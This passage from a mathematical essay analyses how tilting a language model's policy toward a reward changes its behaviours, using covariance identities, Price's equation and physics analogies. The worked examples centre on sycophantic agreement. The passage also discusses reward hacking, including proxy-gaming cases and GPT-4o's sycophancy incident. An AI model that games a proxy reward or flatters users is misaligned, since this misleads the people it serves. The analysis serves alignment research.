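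In a pure tilt the transmission term is zero, because tilting doesn't change the text of a response and so a fixed feature keeps the same value for it. If every answer were instead padded with filler, the average length would rise entirely through the transmission term, with no selection among answers. A feature whose definition changes with β also produces a transmission term, which is the extra term from the product rule in the previous section.

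The transmission term can account for all of the change. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AI programs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. In the simplest case, each program designs exactly one successor, so only one type of program exists at any time. The covariance is then always zero and every change comes from transmission, including changes that reduce fitness, which can fall towards zero over successive generations.

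### Fisher's theorem

When the trait is fitness, the covariance is the variance of fitness. Without mutation, average fitness rises by Var(w)/w̄ in each generation. In continuous time, average Malthusian fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of Malthusian fitness. This is the biological form of the result that average reward increases at the rate Var_β(r).

The statistician Ronald Fisher published a version of this in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness due to natural selection, and that its variance includes only the separate, additive effects of genes. Fisher treated everything else as a change in the environment, including the way one gene's effect depends on which others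 are present. According to Price, readers had mistaken the theorem for a claim that average fitness always increases, which is false for many populations. Selection adapts a species to the conditions of a moment ago, and because those conditions keep changing, Price thought average fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise.

Tilting avoids this problem because the reward function stays fixed. If raters instead become stricter as a model improves, its average score may well go down.

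### Why the covariance does not determine later change

The selection covariance gives the rate of change at one moment. Selection changes the population, which changes the covariance, so the covariance alone can't be used to follow a population through time. Karev credits the geneticist Richard Lewontin with first noticing this limitation, which is called dynamic insufficiency.

Smerlak and Youssef describe the problem with cumulants, a series of numbers that summarise a distribution, starting with the average, the variance and a measure of asymmetry. Under selection without mutation, each cumulant changes at a rate equal to the next one. To predict the average for long we need the variance, to predict the variance we need the third cumulant, and so on without end. In the four-response example, the variance of the reward is 0.49 at β = 0 and is rising at a rate of 0.048, which is the third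 cumulant. Similarly, the rate of change of the covariance of g with r depends on a third-order average involving both.

Three reward distributions with a variance of 1 show how quickly the paths can separate. One is normal, one gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one is exponential.

| β | Rise in average reward, normal | Two values | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
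| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.716 | 9.000 |

All three averages start rising at the same rate, but at β = 0.9 the largest increase is more than twelve times the smallest.

Predicting beyond the initial change requires knowing more about the starting population. Karev shows that if each type's fitness w stays constant, its share after t generations is proportional to its original share times w to the power t. This is an exponential tilt with βr = t·log w. The joint distribution of g and r under the base policy therefore determines the average of g at every β, while their covariance determines only its initial rate of change. Frank similarly says that the standard models of population genetics can predict further ahead than the Price equation because they assume more at the outset.

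The long-run growth of average fitness may depend largely on the tail of the fitness distribution. Smerlak and Youssef prove that if the probability of a fitness above x falls roughly as exp(−x³), average fitness eventually grows as the square root of time. If the probability falls roughly as exp(−x^1.5), average fitness eventually grows as the square of time.

### Magnets

Physicists call the identity the static fluctuation–response relation. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, set out the standard example, a magnet made of many spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The magnetisation M is the sum of the spins. At temperature T, in units that make Boltzmann's constant 1, a magnetic field of strength H multiplies the probability of each arrangement of spins by exp(H·M/T), before rescaling. The field therefore tilts the distribution of arrangements, with M as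 the reward and H/T as the strength. The average magnetisation responds at the rate

d⟨M⟩/dH at H = 0 equals Var₀(M)/T,

where ⟨M⟩ is the average of M. This rate is the magnetic susceptibility. For any other measurable property of the arrangement, the variance is replaced by the covariance of that property with M.

A physicist can thus predict a magnet's response to a weak field by measuring how its magnetisation fluctuates without the field. If two spins are independent, their sum is 2, 0 or −2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its variance is 2. If the spins always point the same way, the sum is 2 or −2 with equal probability and the variance is 4. The aligned pair responds twice as strongly to a weak field, although both pairs have zero average magnetisation without it.

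"Static" means that the relation compares the magnet's settled state with and without the field. It doesn't describe how the magnet settles or how long that takes. The identity for tilted policies is also static, because β labels the policies in a family and need not correspond to the number of training steps.

Diamagnets become magnetised against the field, which a variance alone cannot explain because it cannot be negative. Baker and colleagues attribute this opposing magnetisation to currents that the field induces in the material. The field changes the magnetisation of the individual states as well as their probabilities, much as transmission changes the traits of offspring.

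### Exponential families

In statistics, the tilted policies for a single prompt form an exponential family, with natural parameter β and sufficient statistic r. "Sufficient" means that the total reward of a set of responses contains all the information they provide about β. With several rewards, each with its own strength, the second derivatives of log Z with respect to those strengths form the covariance matrix of the rewards.

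Small effects therefore add. If developers tilt by β₁r₁ + β₂r₂, the average of g changes by approximately β₁·Cov₀(g, r₁) + β₂·Cov₀(g, r₂). Successive tilts with the same reward also add, so a tilt of 0.1 followed by a tilt of 0.2 gives the same policy as a single tilt of 0.3. Any tilted policy can therefore serve as a new base policy, and the identity at β > 0 is the identity at zero applied to the policy already tilted by β.

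The variance of the reward is also the Fisher information about β, so it determines how precisely the strength of a tilt can be estimated from a sample. With n responses, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(n·Var₀(r)) when β is near zero. In the four-response example, 100 responses give a standard error of 0.14, which is too large to distinguish β = 0.1 from no tilt. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 800 responses.

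Bayesian updating is also an exponential tilt, with the log-likelihood as the reward and β = 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the data and rescales to give the posterior. In *The Price equation program*, Frank (2018) places Bayesian updating and natural selection in a common framework, though he describes his larger claim of a universal structure as a conjecture.

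If we weight one observation slightly more heavily, the posterior average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to that quantity's posterior covariance with the observation's log-likelihood. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trace this formula to a 1996 paper by Gustafson and use it to choose training data for neural networks.

### Susceptibilities of neural networks

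Baker and colleagues apply the fluctuation–response relation to a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They consider a probability distribution over possible weights w, proportional to φ(w)·exp(−c·L(w)), where φ is a prior, L is the average loss on the training data and c is a positive constant. Now replace a small fraction h of the training data with data from another source, such as computer code. If ΔL(w) is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data, this multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−c·h·ΔL(w)), before rescaling. The average of any function f(w) then changes at a rate that, divided by c, equals

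χ = −Cov(f, ΔL),

with the covariance taken over the original distribution of weights. They call χ the susceptibility of f.

For example, suppose two reward models are equally likely. One ignores length and has a loss of 0.4 on a test where the longer answer is wrong. The other favours long answers and has a loss of 0.8. On one training pair, where people chose the longer answer, the first model's loss is 0.3 above its average training loss and the second's is 0.3 below its own. The covariance is −0.06, so χ is 0.06. Giving this pair more weight makes the second model more probable, which raises the expected loss on the test.

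Real networks have too many possible weights for this calculation. Baker and colleagues instead sample near the weights that training found, by taking gradient steps with added noise. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, they measured susceptibilities for 16 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. The strongest pattern reflected where words begin and end. The second pattern separated the heads known to help continue repeated sequences from the rest, and it appeared in all four training runs. They name the quality of the sampling as the method's main limitation.

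Wang and colleagues use susceptibilities in reverse, starting with a desired change in behaviour and solving for the data weights that should produce it. They applied this to a reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, that relied too much on length and formatting. They calculated a weight for each of 74,508 preference pairs and retrained the model. Overall accuracy barely changed, but it rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test questions where style pointed to the wrong answer and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style pointed to the right one.

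A serious side effect was that accuracy on easy prompts that should be answered fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal.

These results show that susceptibilities can help choose data, but are weak evidence that the linear formula is accurate. The reweighting was strong enough to make 5.3% of the weights negative, which the researchers handled by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. They acknowledge that a linear approximation may not hold at that strength, which they chose by trial and error.

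The mathematics is the same as for a tilted policy, but the random object is different.

| | Tilted policy | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | responses from one model | weights of possible models |
| Starting distribution | base policy | distribution of weights given the training data |
| Score that drives the tilt | reward r | −ΔL |
| Strength | β | c·h |
| What is measured | feature of a response | function of the weights, such as test loss |

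The reward covariance measures whether agreeable responses from one model tend to score well. A susceptibility measures whether models that fit certain data better also differ in some other respect. We can draw independent responses from a base policy, whereas the weights sampled to estimate a susceptibility are correlated and only approximately follow the intended distribution. Using a susceptibility to predict the effect of new data also requires assuming that retraining changes the network in the way that the distribution of weights changes.

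The two calculations could be combined. With the base policy and feature fixed, the feature's covariance with reward depends on the reward model's weights, so it has its own susceptibility. That susceptibility would estimate how extra weight on a given preference pair changes the initial rate at which optimisation makes a behaviour such as agreement more common.

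## What the covariance predicts about a behaviour

### Yes-or-no behaviours

For a yes-or-no feature, the reward covariance is the mean reward gap multiplied by a factor that depends only on how common the feature is. Let p be the probability of the feature under the base policy for one prompt. Let r₁ be the average reward of responses that have it and r₀ the average reward of those that lack it. Then E₀[g·r] = p·r₁ and E₀[r] = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀, so

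Cov₀(g, r) = p·r₁ − p·(p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀) = p(1 − p)·(r₁ − r₀).

In the four-response example, p(1 − p) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the gap is 0.619, and their product is 0.13.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The initial rates below are for a mean reward gap of 2.

| Base probability p | p(1 − p) | Initial rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.002 |
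| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.020 |

A behaviour that is almost certain has little probability left to gain. A very rare behaviour starts with so little probability to multiply that its initial rate of change can be tiny even when the reward gap is large. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation will barely change how often a base model agrees with the user if the model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes.

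That conclusion is safe only for slight tilting, as the log-odds of the behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)), show. Their rate of change is that of p divided by p(1 − p), so the factor p(1 − p) cancels and leaves the mean reward gap. For the four responses, the log-odds of agreement initially rise at 0.619 per unit of β. Between β = 0 and β = 0.1 they rise by 0.0652, an average rate of 0.652.

Suppose that every response with a certain behaviour earns a reward of 2 and every response without it earns 0. The gap in mean reward between the two groups then stays at 2 for every β, so the log-odds of the behaviour rise linearly with β. If the behaviour starts at a probability of 0.1%, it reaches only 0.12% at β = 0.1 and 0.73% at β = 1, but 29% at β = 3 and 96% at β = 5. A low initial rate is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour will stay rare.

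For rare behaviours, it also helps to look at relative growth. Dividing the initial rate by p gives (1 − p) times the gap, which is almost the gap itself when p is small. In the same example, the behaviour's probability at β = 0.1 is 22% above its starting value, an increase of only 0.02 percentage points.

Something like this happened with ChatGPT. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the company did not find its prevalence especially alarming at the time. Investigators later compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

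This comparison measures the mean reward gap within tasks. It gives the likely direction of change but not its size, because OpenAI did not report how large the gaps were or how common the words were in each dataset. The outputs also came from models already in training, so the gaps may differ from those under the base policy.

Mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without the Nerdy instructions, where this reward did not apply. Exponential tilting can't account for that, because it treats each prompt separately. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer between prompts, helped by later training on the model's own outputs.

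With many prompts, the factor p(1 − p) also weights each prompt's gap. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.02 and a gap of 3 on one prompt, and a probability of 0.5 and a gap of −0.5 on another. The average gap is 1.25, but the covariances are 0.059 and −0.125, so the behaviour initially becomes less common overall. Averaging the gaps, or counting the prompts with a positive gap, can give the wrong direction.

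### Rewards that barely differ

The average reward itself rises at a rate equal to its variance. The variance also limits how fast everything else can change, since a covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations:

|Cov₀(g, r)| ≤ SD₀(g)·SD₀(r).

If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every likely response, slight tilting will barely change any feature, however well the model ranks those responses. Dividing all the rewards in the four-response example by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but reduces the variance from 0.49 to 0.0049 and the initial rate for agreement from 0.13 to 0.013.

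Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result for policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to raise its average reward. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to improvement on any reward function, including the true goal, just as the inequality above applies to any feature.

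They also prove that training with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can improve the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, but in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they also found that both accuracy and variance matter.

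Some of this is only due to units, since a tenfold larger β would undo the division by ten. Razin and colleagues normalise the rewards in their experiments for this reason. But even on a common scale, the variance of the reward depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give widely different scores to the varied answers of one language model and almost identical scores to the answers of another.

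### Change per unit of KL divergence

The KL divergence gives a measure of optimisation pressure that does not depend on the units of the reward. For small β, it is approximately ½β²·Var₀(r), which follows from the derivative that Dong and colleagues calculated. Solving for β gives

β ≈ √(2·KL) / SD₀(r).

Substituting this into the first-order change β·Cov₀(g, r), and writing the covariance as the correlation times the two standard deviations, gives

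change in average g ≈ Corr₀(g, r)·SD₀(g)·√(2·KL).

The standard deviation of the reward cancels. In the four-response example, the correlation between agreement and reward is 0.13/(0.458 × 0.7) = 0.405. The tilt at β = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.00246 nats, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.405 × 0.458 × 0.070 = 0.0130 in the probability of agreement. The actual rise is 0.0139.

This form is convenient for comparing reward models whose scores have different scales. At the same small KL divergence, the model whose scores correlate more strongly with a feature will change that feature more. Comparing covariances alone could give the opposite ranking if the other model's scores were on a larger scale.

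Because of the square root, halving the KL divergence reduces the change in behaviour by only about 29%. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the formula gives SD₀(g)·√(2·KL) as the largest change any reward can produce. A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so at 0.01 nats its probability can change by at most about 0.07. For such features, Pinsker's inequality guarantees the limit of 0.5·√(2·KL) at every KL divergence, whatever method produced the new policy.

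When several prompts share the same β, the average change in the behaviour is approximately √(2·KL) times the average covariance, divided by the square root of the average reward variance. All averages, including the KL, are over prompts. Averaging the separate correlations would generally give a different answer.

### Adding rewards together

Developers often combine several rewards. Small effects add, so each reward contributes its covariance with the behaviour times its weight, and a reward that raises a behaviour can cancel one that lowers it. Suppose the main reward has a covariance of −0.05 with agreement and a second reward, based on user ratings, has a covariance of 0.13. With all the weight on the main reward, agreement initially falls. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total covariance is −0.035 + 0.039 = 0.004, and agreement starts to rise. The direction changes when the second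 reward's weight passes about 0.28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar explanation for an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and published no covariances, so the arithmetic above shows only how such a reversal could happen.

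Additivity also gives the penalty needed to keep a behaviour from changing initially. Subtracting λ·g from the reward lowers the covariance by λ·Var₀(g). For a yes-or-no feature, Var₀(g) is p(1 − p), so the required λ is the mean reward gap. In the four-response example, subtracting 0.619 from the reward of both agreeing responses makes the initial rate of change in agreement zero.

However, such a penalty affects every feature that correlates with the one it targets. Suppose longer answers tend to sound less confident, so that length and confidence have a negative covariance. Subtracting λ times length from the reward then adds the positive term −λ·Cov₀(confidence, length) to the initial rate of change in confidence. The penalty therefore makes answers sound more confident, even though nobody rewarded confidence.

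Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this side effect in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to response length from the reward. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the shift. The runs lasted 600 training steps, so first-order reasoning can suggest why confidence rose but can't be expected to predict how much it rose.

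They also prove that measurements on a fixed test set of responses cannot, in general, distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature. Benchmark responses usually come from sources other than the model about to be trained, and features that are unrelated in them may be strongly related in that model's responses. Forecasting the initial change therefore requires samples from the base policy.

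### Behaviours that the reward never scores

A reward can change a behaviour without depending on it. Suppose a reward model scores only warmth, giving 1 to response A, the warm agreement, and 0 to the other three. It would give a warm correction the same score as a warm agreement, but the base policy never produces a warm correction. The covariance of agreement with this reward is 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.14, so agreement rises slightly faster than under the original reward.

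A positive covariance thus does not imply that the reward model responds to agreement. For this reason, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) criticises using mean reward gaps to explain reward models. In its example, the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, so a reward model that penalises only typos would appear to prefer positive sentiment.

To measure the effect of sentiment itself, they ask a language model to reverse the sentiment of each response and change nothing else. The model also tends to fix typos, which would bias a comparison with the original. They therefore have the model rewrite its output again, back to the original sentiment, and compare the rewards of the two rewrites. Both rewrites have had their typos fixed, so the effect of fixing them cancels. The method assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of rewriting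 and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of sentiment.

The initial change in a behaviour under tilting depends on its covariance with the reward under the base policy, whatever the cause of that covariance. Agreement has no causal effect on the warmth reward, because changing whether a response agrees, while keeping its warmth the same, would not change its score. Tilting still increases agreement initially, because agreement and warmth are positively correlated under the base policy.

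Knowing the cause is more useful for deciding what to fix. Two-thirds of the agreeing responses in the example are warm, and none of the correcting ones are. If developers first taught the base model to make two-thirds of its corrections warm, the covariance between agreement and the warmth reward would fall to zero with no change to the reward model. Someone who concluded from the original covariance that the reward model favours agreement would probably miss this fix.

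### When the reward stands in for a goal

A reward is often a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developers want. Let the feature g be the true value V(x, y) of a response. Average true value then starts to change at the rate Cov₀(V, r), so slight optimisation of the proxy raises it if this covariance is positive and lowers it if negative.

Whether slight tilting helps depends on the goal as well as the reward. Suppose that in the four-response example only the clear correction, C, has any true value V, with V = 1. The covariance of V with the original reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05, so slight tilting helps, even though it also makes agreement more common. If C keeps that value and the long correction, D, has a true value of 0.8, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.66 × 0.9 = −0.094, and slight tilting does harm because it takes probability away from D.

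Writing the proxy as r = V + e, where e is its error, gives

Cov₀(V, r) = Var₀(V) + Cov₀(V, e).

An error unrelated to the true value therefore cannot make slight optimisation harmful, however large the error is. Slight optimisation is harmful only if the proxy overrates bad responses relative to good ones so strongly that Cov₀(V, e) is below −Var₀(V).

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the same idea in *Correlated Proxies* to define a proxy, which must correlate positively with the true reward under the base policy. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

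The correlation was positive in all five environments they examined. One was a traffic simulation in which the true goal was to reduce commuting time and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the optimised policy made self-driving cars block the ramps onto the highway, which let traffic there move quickly while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Optimising the proxy without a penalty for leaving the base policy reduced the true reward in every environment. In the language-model environment, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with the best penalty they tried.

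Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let ΔV and Δr be the changes in their averages under a new policy π. If π uses only responses available to the base policy, then

ΔV/SD₀(V) ≥ (1/ρ)·(Δr/SD₀(r) − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)),

where χ² is the average of π/π₀ under π, minus 1. This is another measure of distance from the base policy.

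For a slight tilt on a single prompt, Δr/SD₀(r) and √χ² are both approximately β·SD₀(r). The bound then guarantees an improvement of about β·SD₀(r)·(1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, while the covariance identity gives β·SD₀(r)·ρ. At ρ = 0.5, these improvements are about 0.27·β·SD₀(r) and 0.5·β·SD₀(r). For any positive correlation, the bound guarantees at least half of the first-order improvement. The bound also applies to policies far from the base, where the identity at β = 0 gives no guarantee.

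Earlier experiments had shown that a positive correlation between proxy and true reward is not enough to prevent reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports this correlation for four environments, each from 30 runs of an agent. Three of the correlations were positive, yet reward hacking still occurred. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, but still high.

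Along an exact tilt, true value can fall only where its covariance with the proxy is negative. It could still fall despite a positive measured correlation, because training may not follow a tilt, or the covariance may have been negative at some point between the two measurements. The correlation could also come from differences between runs that the agent does not control. If some runs begin in easier conditions, both rewards will be higher in those runs, and the correlation will be positive even if the agent's choices trade one reward against the other.

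### Why pooled data can give the wrong sign

The same problem arises with language models when researchers combine responses to different prompts. The covariance over the combined data has two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between the prompt averages.

The second part measures whether prompts with a high average g tend to have a high average reward. It can be large enough to reverse the sign of the total.

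Suppose half of the prompts are the Sydney question from the four-response example, and the other half are a question about an obscure topic on which the base model usually accepts the user's mistake. On the obscure question, agreeing with the user has probability 0.8 and reward −1, and correcting the mistake has probability 0.2 and reward −1.5.

| | Sydney question | Obscure question | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
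| Probability of agreement | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Average reward if agreeing | 1.33 | −1.00 | −0.36 |
| Average reward if correcting | 0.71 | −1.50 | 0.22 |
| Covariance | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.145 |

Agreeing responses score higher than correcting ones on each question, but lower in the pooled data, because most of the agreeing responses are to the obscure question, where every response scores badly. The average within-prompt covariance is 0.105, and the covariance between the prompt averages is −0.25.

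At β = 0.1, the pooled covariance predicts that agreement will fall from 0.55 to 0.5355. The average within-prompt covariance predicts that it will rise to 0.5605, close to the exact value of 0.5609.

Only the within-prompt part of the covariance counts, because the tilt rescales the probabilities separately for each prompt. It can move probability from one answer about Sydney to another, but not from the obscure question to the Sydney question, since users decide how often each question comes up.

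The pooled covariance would be correct if we tilted the prompts and responses together, with a single Z(β) for the whole collection. High-scoring prompts would then become more common. In the example, such a tilt at β = 0.1 reduces agreement to 0.536, close to the pooled prediction. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies a tilt of this general kind, which makes some situations more common while the decision in each stays the same. It also finds that true value changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy score, but this covariance is across situations, so the change comes from differences between prompts.

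In practice, when training data is chosen by score, responses to different prompts compete for selection. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to select the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but it lowered the human helpfulness ratings of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The score differences between prompts were thus useful for selecting data, although they would have no effect on a tilted policy.

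Pooling data from different kinds of prompts can also hide differences in the sign of a correlation. In an audit of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.178 between response length and sycophancy score over 1,200 responses. The correlation was 0.548 for prompts in which the user claimed authority, but −0.163 for prompts in which the user sought praise, because the most sycophantic answers there were short and effusive. Each category also pools different prompts, so the correlations for individual prompts could differ again.

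A strong enough pooled correlation guarantees a positive average covariance within prompts. Let b be the share of the variance of g that lies between prompts. The covariance between prompt averages is at most √b·SD(g)·SD(r), using the pooled standard deviations. So if the pooled correlation exceeds √b, the average covariance within prompts must be positive, while a weaker correlation leaves its sign uncertain. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that b is 0.26 for the helpfulness ratings in their main dataset, so a pooled correlation above 0.51 between those ratings and a reward would be enough.

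It is usually easier to measure the within-prompt covariance directly, which takes at least two responses to each prompt. If (g, r) and (g′, r′) are the feature values and rewards of two independent responses from the base policy, then

Cov₀(g, r) = ½·E₀[(g − g′)·(r − r′)].

Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in the differences, so averaging this product over many prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the reward covariance, even with only two responses per prompt. A dataset with one response per prompt, such as an ordinary conversation log, cannot provide this estimate, however large it is.

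## How far the first-order prediction reaches

The reward covariance is the slope at β = 0 of the curve of expected behaviour against β. In the four-response example, a straight line with that slope gives almost exactly the right agreement rate at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it gives 0.430, but the true rate is 0.503.

### How the slope changes

At strength β the slope is Cov_β(g, r), so the second derivative of average g is the rate at which this covariance changes. Write ḡ and r̄ for the averages of g and r under π_β. The covariance is the sum of π_β(y)·(g − ḡ)·(r − r̄) over all responses, and each probability π_β(y) changes at the rate π_β(y)·(r − r̄). The averages ḡ and r̄ also change, but this has no effect on the sum, because g − ḡ and r − r̄ both average to zero. Therefore

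d²/dβ² E_β[g] = E_β[(g − ḡ)·(r − r̄)²].

This is the covariance of the feature with the squared distance of the reward from its average. It is positive when the feature tends to be more common among responses whose rewards are far from the average, whether high or low.

In the four-response example at β = 0, the contributions of A, B, C and D are 0.1694, 0.0567, −0.0015 and −0.0486, which add up to 0.176. Half of this sum is the coefficient of β² in the quadratic approximation, 0.3 + 0.13β + 0.088β².

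| β | Linear | Quadratic | Exact | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3130 | 0.3139 | 0.3139 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.430 | 0.518 | 0.503 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.912 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 0.690 | 1.482 | 0.887 | 1.138 |

The quadratic approximation is much more accurate than the straight line up to β = 1, but less accurate at β = 3, where it gives a probability above 1. Adding more terms does not make the approximation accurate for every β. Z(β) equals zero at the imaginary number β = πi, so the full power series converges only for β below π (about 3.14).

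The first-order prediction is exact at every β if g and r are jointly normal under the base policy. Tilting then shifts their means but not their covariance, so the slope stays constant. A yes-or-no feature can't be normally distributed, but a feature such as length might be approximately normal over the range that matters.

### A bound on the error

Suppose g lies between 0 and 1 and the rewards span a range R, the highest minus the lowest. Since g − ḡ is never larger than 1 in size, the second derivative is at most Var_β(r) in size. The variance of a number that stays within an interval of length R is at most R²/4, which it reaches when half the probability lies at each end. By Taylor's theorem, the error of the linear prediction is at most ½β² times the largest second derivative between 0 and β, so

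|E_β[g] − E₀[g] − β·Cov₀(g, r)| ≤ β²R²/8.

The prediction has the right sign whenever β·|Cov₀(g, r)| exceeds this bound, which means for every positive β below 8·|Cov₀(g, r)|/R².

In the four-response example R is 2, so the bound at β = 0.1 is 0.005, and the actual error is 0.0009. The bound guarantees the sign of the change for β below 0.26. Agreement rises at every β, so this guarantee is very cautious. It is weaker for rare behaviours, because their covariances are small even when their mean reward gaps are large.

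For yes-or-no features, the log-odds give a better guarantee. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) under the base policy among responses with the feature, and m₀ the average among those without it. The log-odds of the feature rise by log m₁ − log m₀, so the feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, as Shapira and colleagues show. Let r₁ and r₀ be the average rewards of the same two groups. By Hoeffding's lemma, log m₁ lies between β·r₁ and β·r₁ + β²R²/8, and the same bounds hold for log m₀ with r₀ in place of r₁. The change in log-odds therefore differs from β·(r₁ − r₀) by at most β²R²/8, and it is certain to have the same sign as r₁ − r₀ when β is below 8·|r₁ − r₀|/R².

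This limit does not depend on how common the feature is. It is at least four times the earlier limit, because the covariance is the gap times p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is at most one quarter. In the four-response example, this limit is 1.24.

### Exact formulas for any strength

There are two ways to write the change exactly. The first, which appeared earlier as a form of Price's equation, uses only the base policy:

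E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z(β).

Shapira and colleagues also prove this formula. In principle, one set of base samples gives the change at every β, although reweighted samples become unreliable when β is large.

The second formula adds up the slopes along the way:

E_β[g] − E₀[g] = ∫₀^β Cov_b(g, r) db.

In the four-response example, the covariance is 0.130 at b = 0, 0.210 at b = 0.5 and 0.250 at b = 1. Simpson's rule, which estimates an integral from the integrand's values at the two ends and the midpoint, gives a rise of 0.2031, compared with the exact rise of 0.2030. Three covariance measurements were enough here, but those at b = 0.5 and b = 1 require samples from the tilted policies or reweighted base samples.

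Zhou and colleagues similarly write the KL divergence as the integral of b·Var_b(r) from 0 to β. Since the variance is at most R²/4, the KL divergence is at most β²R²/8, which equals the bound on the error.

### Features that move without a covariance

A feature's average can change even when its covariance with reward is zero. Suppose the rewards −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely, and g is 1 for the two extreme rewards and 0 for the middle one. The averages of g·r and r are both zero, so the covariance is zero. The second derivative of the average of g at β = 0 is 2/9, so for small β the average rises by about β²/9. The exact average is 2cosh(β)/(1 + 2cosh(β)), which goes from 0.667 at β = 0 to 0.755 at β = 1 and 0.883 at β = 2.

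The tilt adds more probability to the response with reward 1 than it removes from the one with reward −1. More generally, if responses with and without a yes-or-no feature have the same average reward, tilting at first makes the feature more common when rewards vary more among the responses that have it. Suppose a model can answer a hard question with a bold guess or a careful hedge, and the two earn the same average reward. If guesses earn either a lot or very little, while hedges always earn close to the average, tilting will at first favour guessing.

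This also limits penalties that only cancel the covariance, such as the 0.619 penalty on agreement in the four-response example. Rewards there vary more among the agreeing responses (variance 0.89) than among the correcting ones (0.20), so agreement still rises under the penalty, from 0.300 to 0.353 at β = 1.

A feature keeps the same average at every β only if its average is the same at each level of reward. This condition is much stronger than zero covariance, so a researcher who checks only the covariance may miss a large change.

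### When the direction reverses

A feature can also become more common at first but end up below its base rate, or the reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, in which every response that agrees with the user earns the same moderate reward and a few that correct the user earn a very high one. Suppose that 30% of responses agree and each earns 1. The other 70% correct the user, and each earns 5 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise.

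The average reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.25 for correcting, a gap of 0.75, so the covariance is 0.21 × 0.75 = 0.1575. The linear prediction is that agreement will rise.

| β | Linear prediction | Exact agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.314 |
| 0.3 | 0.347 | 0.330 |
| 0.55 | 0.387 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 | 0.426 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.122 |

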